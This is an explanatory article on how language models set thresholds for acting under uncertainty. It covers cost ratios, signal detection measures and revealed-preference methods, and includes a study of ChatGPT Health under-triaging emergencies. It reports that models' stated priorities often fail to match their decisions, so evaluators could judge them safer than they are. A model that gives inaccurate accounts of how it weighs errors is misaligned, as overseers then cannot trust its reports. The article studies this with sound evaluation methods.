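# Why language models that know the answer still pick the wrong threshold for action

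## How the costs of errors set the threshold for acting

People use language models to advise patients, screen posts on social networks, sort security alerts and carry out office tasks. Much of this work requires choosing whether to act while the facts are uncertain. That choice depends on how likely it is that action is warranted, and on how bad it would be to act wrongly or to hold back wrongly. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, treats these as separate questions, and a model can be good at judging the likelihood but bad at weighing the two mistakes. The relative harm of the mistakes sets the action threshold, the probability above which a decision-maker acts, whether by referring a patient, removing a post or calling a software tool.

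Suppose a patient's symptoms leave a 20% chance of an emergency, and missing an emergency does ten times the harm of a needless trip to the emergency department. If the needless trip counts as 1 unit of harm, telling the patient to wait has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while referring the patient has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Referral is therefore the better advice, even though the patient probably has nothing urgent. A model that advises against referral because an emergency is unlikely has assessed the patient correctly but chosen the wrong action.

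### Referring or waiting

The same sum works for any patient. Write p for the probability of an emergency, c_FN for the cost of a missed one (a false negative) and c_FP for the cost of a needless referral (a false positive). Waiting costs p × c_FN on average, and referring costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Referral is cheaper once p × c_FN exceeds (1 − p) × c_FP. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold for referring:

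t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability threshold for acting from the cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a false alarm. At a ratio of 1 the threshold is 50%, at 5 it is 16.7%, and at 10 it is 9.1%, or one in eleven. One of the paper's test cases concerns a student who has failed every course so far. Unneeded academic support costs 100 and a dropout that nobody tried to prevent costs 1,000, so the threshold for stepping in is 9.1%, the same as with costs of 1 and 10. If a false alarm is instead ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 90.9%, or ten in eleven.

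To escalate is to pass a case to a higher level of care or scrutiny, or to a person. Sending home the patient with a 20% risk is under-escalation, because the costs of the two errors favoured referral. Referring a patient with a 5% risk would be over-escalation at the same cost ratio. Both terms describe the decision given what was knowable at the time, so referring the patient with a 20% risk is still correct if they turn out to have indigestion.

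Work on these thresholds predates language models. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out the probabilities at which a doctor should move from withholding treatment to testing, and from testing to treating. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave the general threshold for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. In Elkan's example, a bank is right to refuse a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Elkan also noted that a standard classifier, built to be right as often as possible, implicitly uses a threshold of 50%, which treats the two errors as equally bad. He advised leaving the training data unchanged, getting probabilities from the classifier, and using those probabilities and the costs to make the decision.

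Someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is. Two doctors can agree on a 20% probability and still give the patient different advice because they weigh the errors differently. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic may reasonably want different trade-offs, and that hospitals deliberately accept false alarms in their stroke and sepsis protocols.

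### Acting alone or paying for a person's time

An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, faces a slightly different choice. It has an answer, and it can either act on it or hand the case to a person. The person's time costs the same whether or not the agent's answer was right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out the rule for this case. Let q be the probability that the agent is right. Acting alone costs (1 − q) × the error cost on average, and escalating costs the escalation cost, full stop. The agent should therefore escalate when

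q < 1 − (escalation cost / error cost)

If an error is four times as bad as taking up a person's time with a question, the threshold for acting without asking is 75% confidence. For an agent that is 70% sure, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if it acts and 1 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected loss from acting falls to 0.8, so it should act.

| Cost of a miss or error, relative to a referral or escalation | Refer when the chance of an emergency is above | Escalate when the chance of being wrong is above | In other words, act alone when the chance of being right is at least |
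|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | never | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% | 90% |

The middle columns are close but never equal because the referral formula includes a cost only for needless referrals, while the agent's formula includes one for every escalation. The agent's threshold is therefore slightly higher. A patient with a 9.5% risk falls between the two thresholds. The expected cost of waiting is 0.95, and the expected cost of referring is 0.905 if only needless referrals count, or 1 if every referral does.

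*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general formula that covers both. It subtracts the cost of a needed intervention from the cost of a miss, because a sick patient who gets treated still bears some harm. In the paper's example of surgery for suspected ovarian cancer, a missed cancer costs 95, a detected one 15 and an unnecessary operation 5. The benefit of catching a cancer is then 80, and the threshold for operating is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. For the agent, the same subtraction reduces the error cost from 4 to 3, since a person's time would have cost 1 anyway. With costs of 1 and 3, the referral formula gives 25%, which is the agent's rule. The two formulas therefore agree once "the cost of a miss" means the same thing in both, and anyone who states a ratio to a model should say which meaning they intend.

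People are more often confused about which direction a threshold works in than about how to calculate it. A low threshold for escalating leads a model to escalate more often, because less risk is enough to trigger it, while a low threshold for acting alone leads it to escalate less often, because it needs less confidence to go ahead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju make a mistake about this in their introduction, where they attribute the lower threshold to models that prefer to escalate. Their results correctly attribute it to models that prefer to act. It therefore helps to always name the action that a threshold governs.

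The agent's rule also assumes that the person answers correctly. This holds by construction in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, since the human's recorded choice is the correct answer. If the person errs in one case in ten, escalating also risks an error, so at a ratio of 4 the threshold for acting alone drops from 75% to 65%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates a rule for yes-or-no questions that Chow published in 1970. If an error costs 1 and a refusal to answer costs c, the rule is to answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and refuse in between. With c at 0.25, that means refusing whenever the probability is between 25% and 75%.

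Real systems can often choose between acting, not acting and deferring. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single cost function that covers false positives, false negatives and a fixed cost for deferring. If a phone call to a nurse could settle the first patient's case at a cost of 0.5, waiting would have the lowest expected cost below a 5% risk, referral above 50%, and the call in between. The patient with a 20% risk should then get the call (0.5, against 0.8 for referral and 2 for waiting), even though the risk and the harm of either mistake are unchanged. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described an email assistant that made this kind of choice. It estimated the chance that a user wanted to schedule a meeting, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, depending on that chance and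 the cost of a wrong guess.

### Three separate ways to fail

A model that sends home patients it should refer may have any of three faults, alone or together.

A model may be poor at discrimination, which means separating cases that warrant action from cases that don't. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case that warrants action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

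A model with a high AUROC may still be poorly calibrated. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. For example, if a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of a condition, about ten in a hundred of them have it. Halving every probability that this model reports would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but the model would no longer be well calibrated.

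Or its threshold may be wrong for the costs.

An invented example shows how little it helps to fix only one fault. Among 100 patients, 10 have an emergency. A model sorts the patients into a worrying group of 20, which contains 8 of the emergencies, and a reassuring group of 80, which contains the other 2. It reports a risk of 5% for the first group and 1% for the second, but the true risks are 40% and 2.5%. It refers patients only when the reported risk is above 50%. Each missed emergency costs 10 and each needless referral costs 1. The model refers nobody and misses all 10 emergencies, for a total cost of 100.

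Correcting only the probabilities, the threshold or the discrimination leaves the cost at 100, because the model still refers nobody. If the probabilities are corrected to 40% and 2.5%, both remain below the 50% threshold. If only the threshold is corrected, to 9.1%, the reported 5% is still too low. If the model discriminates perfectly, with all ten emergencies in one group and nobody else in it, but still reports 5%, that is also below the 50% threshold. Correcting the probabilities and the threshold together, with the original groups, makes the model refer the worrying 20. That produces 12 needless referrals and 2 misses, for a cost of 32. No threshold can do better with those groups (referring everyone costs 90), so the remaining 32 is due to imperfect discrimination.

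A shortcut in the example is to apply a threshold of 3% to the model's own faulty estimates, which picks out the same 20 patients and also brings the cost to 32. A badly calibrated model can therefore still make good decisions if it ranks cases well and someone fits the threshold to its particular errors.

A model's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-offs open to it when its discrimination is fixed. The curve plots the hit rate, the share of warranted cases acted on, against the false-alarm rate, the share of unwarranted cases acted on, for every possible threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve. Wynants and colleagues use an ovarian cancer model as an example. With a threshold of 50%, it catches 76% of cancers and flags 10% of benign tumours. With a threshold of 20%, it catches 93% and flags 20%. With the 6% threshold that their costs imply, it catches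 98% and flags 39%. They conclude that a risk model has no single hit rate, so a published hit rate is of little use without its threshold.

Changing the threshold moves a model along its curve, while better discrimination raises the curve. The best point on the curve depends on the cost ratio and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are true cases. The base rate becomes important when true cases are rare.

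The ROC curve does not show calibration, and poor calibration can have large effects. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The formulas had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the customary 20% threshold for treatment, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the second selected 206 because it overestimated risk. The second formula would have led to overtreatment despite its slightly higher AUROC.

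A poorly calibrated agent can look as if it is using the wrong threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in an agent's confidence shifts its effective threshold by the same amount. For example, an agent whose confidence is ten points too high and whose threshold for acting alone is 75% behaves just like a well-calibrated agent with a threshold of 65%. Actions alone cannot distinguish the two faults, which is why the studies of language models also collect the models' probabilities. In emergency triage, Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated, even though the models ranked the clearest cases well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99.

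### A threshold that nobody set

A hospital that installs a conventional risk score has to choose a cut-off for acting on it. A language model can recommend "go to the emergency department" or "see your doctor this week" without anyone setting a threshold, but its choices still imply one. Suppose a model is asked only for probabilities for a few hundred patients, and on a separate occasion it refers nearly everyone it had placed above 30% and hardly anyone below. It is behaving as if its threshold for referring were 30%. Solving the referral formula for the cost ratio gives (1 − 0.3) / 0.3, or about 2.3, so the model acts as though a missed emergency were a little over twice as bad as a needless referral. The ratio cannot be worked out from the advice alone, because a model may send a patient home either because it estimates a very low risk or because it gives little weight to a missed emergency.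 Real models do not switch cleanly at one value, so the threshold has to be estimated statistically. The ratio describes behaviour and need not correspond to any quantity stored inside the model, but it has the same consequences for patients as a ratio chosen on purpose. Yamin and colleagues found that it differs considerably from model to model, and even within one model according to how much reasoning it does before answering.

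## How to find the threshold a model is using

An evaluator can find a model's threshold by applying signal detection theory to its decisions and the correct answers. Another way is to use the decisions and the model's own probabilities with revealed preference, a method economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. The model's own account of its threshold is quicker to get than either but is a poor guide to what it does.

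### Counting hits and false alarms

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study perception. People listening for a faint tone may report it often because they hear well or because they tend to say yes, and the share of correct answers does not separate the two. In the theory, every case supplies some evidence for acting. Cases that warrant action supply more on average than cases that don't, but the two groups overlap. The decision-maker acts whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence in the two groups follows normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread.

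Discrimination is then the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, written d'. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the standard formulas to models that must decide whether to act. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate,

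d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means the model tends to hold back, and a negative c means it tends to act.

Suppose two models each triage 1,000 patients, 500 of whom have an emergency.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.69 | 0.93 |
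| False-alarm rate | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| d' | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| c | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Missed emergencies | 155 | 35 |
| Needless referrals | 35 | 155 |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 10 and a needless referral 1 | 1,585 | 505 |

For Model A, z(0.69) is 0.496 and z(0.07) is −1.476. Their difference, d', is 1.97, and half their sum with the sign reversed, c, is 0.49. Model B makes the same numbers of errors with the two kinds swapped, so it has the same d' and the opposite c. Both models also have the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of emergencies referred and the share of other patients sent home. Yet Model A's weighted error total is three times Model B's, because a missed emergency counts ten times as much as a needless referral. If the weights were reversed, Model B's total would be three times Model A's.

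Dong and colleagues report a real pair like this on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models call a software tool when they should. The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. Gemma therefore needs a lower threshold for calling the tool and Phi a higher one, but a developer who saw only the accuracies would have no reason to treat them differently.

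A model that discriminates better can still predict less accurately if its criterion is misplaced. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B discriminated better than GPT-5.2, with a d' of 3.29 against 2.40, but it predicted refusal much too readily, with a c of −0.86 against +0.18. Llama's predictions were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2. On the requests that each model nearly always answered, Llama's predictions were wrong 31% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2. The order of the two models reversed when Gondil counted only full refusals, because Llama's accuracy barely changed while GPT-5.2's fell to 56.8%.

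An evaluator who knows the base rate can convert a criterion into an implied cost ratio. Under the theory's assumptions, the evidence at the threshold is e^(d' × c) times as common among emergencies as among other patients. This factor is 2.63 for Model A and 0.38 for Model B. Since half the patients have an emergency, Model A refers when the probability of an emergency exceeds 72% and Model B when it exceeds 28%, which imply cost ratios of about 0.4 and 2.6. Both are too low, because the correct ratio is ten. The best criterion would be about −1.17, which refers 98% of the emergencies and 57% of the other patients for a total cost of about 364. If only one patient in ten had an emergency, Model B's hit and false-alarm rates would instead imply a threshold of 4% and a cost ratio of about 24.

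### What can distort a criterion

The criterion, c, depends on which cases a benchmark includes, because the formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the averages of the warranted and unwarranted cases. For example, a model might have a threshold of 0 on some scale of evidence. On a benchmark where unwarranted cases average −1 and warranted cases average +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, its hit rate is 84%, its false-alarm rate is 16%, and c is 0. On another benchmark, the warranted cases are more obvious and average +2. The hit rate rises to 98% and the false-alarm rate stays at 16%, so c falls to −0.5 and the model seems biased toward acting, although its threshold has not moved.

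Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a test with a fixed scale of evidence, to get around this problem. Across 18 models, a model's criterion on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with its criterion on When2Call (−0.01). It is therefore reasonable to compare two models' criteria on the same benchmark, but not to compare one model's criterion in triage with another's in content moderation.

The wording of the questions can also mislead. If "yes" always means acting, a model that tends to answer "no" will look reluctant to act. Dong and colleagues checked 16 models by adding reversed questions, such as whether using a tool would be a mistake. In four of the models, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for "no", but the other twelve were still reluctant to act.

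Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption that the evidence has equal spread for correct and incorrect answers. The test covered three models with seven or eight billion parameters and used 168,000 answers to factual questions. The evidence was the probability that a model assigned to the words of its own answer. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) at a range of thresholds gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, which means the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

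Unequal spread makes d' change with the threshold, which it should not. With a slope of 0.6, a model might have a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, giving a d' of 2.09. Lowering its threshold could raise the rates to 89% and 31%, giving a d' of 1.70, as if the model had become worse at telling the cases apart. A related measure, d_a, corrects for the slope and is 1.82 both times. But estimating the slope requires results at several thresholds, so small differences in d' or c mean little when there is only one pair of rates.

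Cacioli also found that temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, changed both the discrimination and the criterion. Evaluators should therefore keep temperature fixed when comparing models.

A smaller problem is that z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. The usual correction, which Cacioli used, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by. A model that catches all 64 emergencies in a test then has a hit rate of 64.5/65, or 99.2%, and a z of 2.42.

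### Inferring the costs from the choices

Revealed preference compares a model's decisions with the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Yamin and colleagues could therefore estimate the models' cost ratios from all 1,248 cases in their triage study, including many in which doctors were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department.

Yamin and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in their study of revealed preferences. They described a patient to the model and asked how likely a condition was, without mentioning costs or any decision. In a fresh context, with no record of the earlier answer, they gave the model the same description and asked for a decision. They repeated this for many patients, then calculated which costs would best explain the decisions, given the probabilities. Leaving costs out of the first question is a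 sensible precaution, because Yamin and colleagues later found that small models' stated probabilities shifted when the prompt included payoffs.

To allow for inconsistent choices near the threshold, the method uses a logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices, in which the chance of an action rises smoothly as it becomes more worthwhile. For a choice between referring and waiting,

log-odds of referring = [p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP] / β

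where p is the stated probability of an emergency. The part in square brackets is the expected cost of waiting minus the expected cost of referring, and β is the amount of noise in the choices. When the two expected costs are equal, the log-odds are 0 and the model refers half the time. As a function of p, the formula is a straight line with an intercept of −c_FP / β and a slope of (c_FP + c_FN) / β.

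Suppose the line that best fits a model's decisions has an intercept of −3 and a slope of 12. It crosses zero at 3/12, so the model's threshold for referring is 25%, and the implied cost ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The line also shows how sharp the threshold is. This model refers about 14% of the patients whose risk it puts at 10%, half of those at 25%, and 95% of those at 50%.

The fitted line can recover only the ratio of the two costs, because it provides two numbers and there are three unknowns (the two costs and the noise, β). A false alarm cost of 3 and a miss cost of 9, with β at 1, produce the line above, and so do costs of 30 and 90 with β at 10. The fit therefore can't distinguish a model with high costs and noisy choices from one with proportionally lower costs and less noise. Yamin and colleagues set β to 1 and report only ratios.

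The researchers applied the method to GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models faced four diagnostic questions: whether a patient had structural heart disease, whether a person had diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child had a fever, and whether a crying infant had colic. On each question, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The fit therefore included a loss for deferring and produced two ratios, one comparing a miss with a false alarm and the other a deferral with a false alarm.

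Yamin and colleagues tested how well the implied costs described a model by counting the cases in which it made the decision with the lowest expected cost. They then repeated the count using costs the model gave when asked, either for the condition in general or for the particular patient.

| Model | Decisions matching the implied costs | Matching the model's own costs, asked in general | Matching the model's own costs, asked for each patient |
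|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The seriousness of each error implied by the models' decisions matches 61–82% of decisions, while their general answers match only 24–58%. The models often rated a missed case as relatively more serious than their decisions implied. Anyone who asked a model for its priorities before deploying it could therefore conclude that it was safer than it was.

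The comparison is a little unfair to the self-reports, partly because Yamin and colleagues scored the implied costs on the same decisions they had used to estimate them. This probably matters little for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, where the gap is 58 points, but it could matter for Llama, where the gap is less than one point when the question concerns a particular patient. The prompt also asked what the relative costs "should be", so the answers may be recommendations rather than attempts at self-description, and a person can sincerely recommend a ratio of ten but act on a ratio of two. Either way, the answers are a poor guide to behaviour.

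The implied costs can score highly simply because a model defers almost every time, as models did in some conditions. A low enough cost of deferral will explain that policy whatever the probabilities are. This may be how GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 98.6% on the diabetes question, where its self-reported costs matched none of its decisions. When a model rarely commits to a diagnosis, its choices also provide little evidence of how it weighs a miss against a false alarm.

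An evaluator who shows the model its own probability before it decides is measuring the threshold for a different prompt. Doing so raised the match to between 85% and 100%, but it also changed the implied penalties, because the models became more willing to commit to a diagnosis.

Models are better at predicting their own actions than at stating how heavily they weigh each kind of error. In Gondil's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7% of the time when predicting whether it would refuse a request. But for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the ones closest to its threshold, accuracy ranged from 56% to 79% across the four models. These requests are the hardest to predict by any method, and they are also the ones that would locate the threshold.

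### Whether the stated probability is the one that matters

The implied cost ratio is correct only if the probability a model states is the one it acts on. Suppose a model refers patients when it puts their risk above 30%, but states half that risk when asked. The fit would find a threshold of 15% and an implied cost ratio of 5.7, when the true ratio is 2.3. The 15% threshold would predict referrals as well as if the model had stated the risk it acts on, but it would be wrong to say that the model treats a miss as nearly six times as bad as a false alarm.

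Yamin and colleagues tried several ways of disturbing the probabilities in their revealed-preference study:

- Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median implied cost ratios by at most 2.5%.
- Averaging five stated probabilities for each patient, in place of one, changed the ratios by less than 2%.
- Mentioning the costs when asking for the probability changed the ratio of a miss to a false alarm by a median of 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models, and by 0.59 for Llama.

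These checks deal well with random error, but a consistent bias such as the halving above would survive the noise and the averaging.

A more direct test is to check whether the stated probability includes all the information the model uses to decide. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, with the same four models and four diagnostic questions. If the probability is complete, knowing the model's decision as well should not help to predict who is ill. If, among patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the ones it doesn't, its decisions must draw on information that the 20% figure leaves out.

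All 16 combinations of model and question failed this test. Recalibrating the probabilities did not help because it could not recover information they lacked. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama.

Decisions must also move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were compatible with this, but the decisions could also have stayed flat in places. In the remaining one, Llama on childhood fever, they moved in the wrong direction.

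Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test from a model's outputs without assuming something about its preferences. A model that passes both behaves like some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities, but it might still be misreporting them. The model that halves its probabilities would pass, because halving discards no information and keeps the patients in the same order.

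There is more reason to trust the probabilities that newer models state. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The questions asked for a probability, two ratings and 13 decisions. They then tested whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models, and the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the other answers combined. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for those answers. The stated probability is therefore a reasonable basis for measuring a strong current model's threshold, but a small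 model needs checking first.

Asking for the probability and the decision in separate contexts can make the threshold look more blurred than it is. A model that reasons before answering may reason differently each time, so the two answers may reflect different estimates of the risk. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half the variation in the probabilities stated for the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. Asking for several probabilities and averaging them reduces this problem.

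### Models without a single threshold

Both methods will produce a number even for a model that has no stable threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju defined a model's threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time, but they found that several models' escalation rates rose at some points as accuracy increased, instead of falling steadily. The cause could be noise or some other feature of the cases, but a single threshold describes such a model badly.

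Smolin and Wilder found that capable models switched almost entirely at one probability, while weaker models changed their behaviour gradually and erratically. The weaker models' thresholds also depended on how the prompt presented the same payoffs, and were often higher when it described the action as a bet. For these models, a threshold measured with one wording may not hold for another, so an evaluator should use the wording that will be used in practice.

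The ROC curve offers another check on whether a model applies one threshold to its stated probabilities. If it does, its decisions should fall on the curve traced by those probabilities. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues made this comparison for ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, using probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it. The service caught fewer emergencies than a single threshold on those probabilities would have caught at the same false-alarm rate. A high threshold for referring could not explain the whole shortfall, and Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have weighed missed emergencies against false alarms consistently from case to case. They could not query the version that produced the decisions, so differences between the service and the bare model could also explain the shortfall.

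## Medical triage: missed emergencies and needless referrals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives the public health advice, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it would send people with emergencies to hospital. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reported that it failed to do so in more than half of clear emergencies. Several other groups have since reused the team's test cases, so we can ask how much of the failure came from the threshold for referral.

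### The ChatGPT Health study

The team wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), three physicians independently judged the urgency of each of the 60 cases, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They chose among four levels: A for patients who could safely stay at home, B for those who should see a doctor within weeks, C for those who should see one within 24–48 hours, and D for those who should go to the emergency department immediately. Half the cases had one correct level, and the other half were "edge" cases, for which either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

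Each case ran in 16 variants, for a total of 960 conversations. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of transport, and whether the case included a remark playing down the symptoms. The prompt instructed the service to give a short explanation, a single letter and a confidence score, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

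For the cases with one correct level, the results were:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

Medical studies call missed emergencies under-triage and needless referrals over-triage. ChatGPT Health made both errors, which is possible because a model's level of caution can differ from one threshold to another. A four-level scale has three thresholds: for seeing a doctor at all, for seeing one within two days, and for going to the emergency department. The service had a low threshold for recommending a doctor's visit and apparently a high one for recommending the emergency department.

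The 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The service under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It missed no emergencies in 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, which the team tested separately as textbook emergencies. Across all 192 responses, it missed the emergency in 33, or 17%. The 52% figure therefore applies to two emergencies that develop gradually, and the rate for emergencies in general could be much lower.

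The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one response the service wrote that the condition "is unstable and needs prompt treatment", yet it chose the 24–48 hour option. Ramaswamy told Mount Sinai that the service had identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in an asthma case but still advised waiting. The service also stressed reassuring signs, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, so we can't tell from its explanations whether it underestimated the risk or recognized it but required too high a risk before referring.

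In the ketoacidosis scenario, adding laboratory results made the service less likely to refer. It missed the emergency in 5 of 16 responses with the results and in none without them. The results met the criteria for ketoacidosis, but in several explanations the service cited normal potassium or kidney function as reassuring. In the edge cases, a remark playing down the symptoms raised the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care.

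One failure in the study clearly came from poor discrimination rather than a wrong threshold. ChatGPT Health can display an alert directing users to a suicide crisis line. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses about people with active suicidal thoughts and an identified method, the group at highest risk, and in 25 of 128 responses about other people with suicidal thoughts. Because it appeared about as often in the lower-risk cases as in the highest-risk ones, lowering its threshold would mostly produce more alerts in the wrong places.

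Pulse Today, a British site for health professionals, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, and that the company continually updates the model. OpenAI had also said in a news release, quoted by Healthcare Brew (2026), that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". This disclaimer is a weak defense, since users can ask how soon to see a doctor without asking for a diagnosis or treatment. The objection about typical use is stronger, because the study's prompt barred the model from asking questions and required it to answer with a letter.

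### Good ranking, too few referrals

Yamin and colleagues reduced the four levels to the single decision of whether to send the patient to the emergency department now. They excluded the 384 edge variants in which physicians accepted either C or D, leaving 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. ChatGPT Health had a hit rate of about 48% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. In the original data, at least 50 of the 512 patients without an emergency got a needless referral, and nearly all of those 50 or more should have seen a doctor within two days or, in some edge cases, within weeks.

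The researchers then gave several models the same cases directly, asking separately for a probability and a yes-or-no decision. Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. The AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 for all the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service.

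Those AUROCs are the main reason to suspect the threshold. With ranking that good, some cut-off on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would catch most emergencies with fairly few false alarms. If a service built on that model catches only half, the most likely explanation is that its threshold for referral is too high. Consistent with this, GPT-5-mini caught more emergencies when the prompt said that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral.

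The difference in thresholds matters a great deal if missing an emergency is much worse than making a needless referral. If it is 10 times as bad, ChatGPT Health's 33 misses and roughly 50 needless referrals do as much harm as 380 needless referrals. A model at the worse end of both ranges, catching 94% of emergencies and needlessly referring 28% of the other patients, would miss about 4 emergencies and make about 143 needless referrals, which is equivalent to 183 needless referrals. ChatGPT Health would be the better choice only if a miss were less than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless referral.

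However, the service caught fewer emergencies than a high threshold alone would explain, as the earlier comparison with GPT-5-mini's ROC curve showed. The shortfall was much smaller when Yamin and colleagues used all 1,248 cases and counted the edge cases as emergencies.

Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce ChatGPT Health because OpenAI has not disclosed its standing instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. They found that GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with the service's more often than any other model's did, which supports the choice of comparison. But the models answered a yes-or-no question, while ChatGPT Health could choose "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", an attractive compromise for a patient who is ill but not collapsing. That middle option may explain some of the gap between 48% and 94–100%.

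The high AUROCs also come from easy cases, because the 64 emergencies are variants of two scenarios and the comparison leaves out the cases physicians disagreed on. With these edge cases included, the AUROCs of the models using high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. Those models still ranked cases well, so the threshold probably accounts for much of the service's under-triage, but the data aren't enough to determine how much.

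### Default cost ratios

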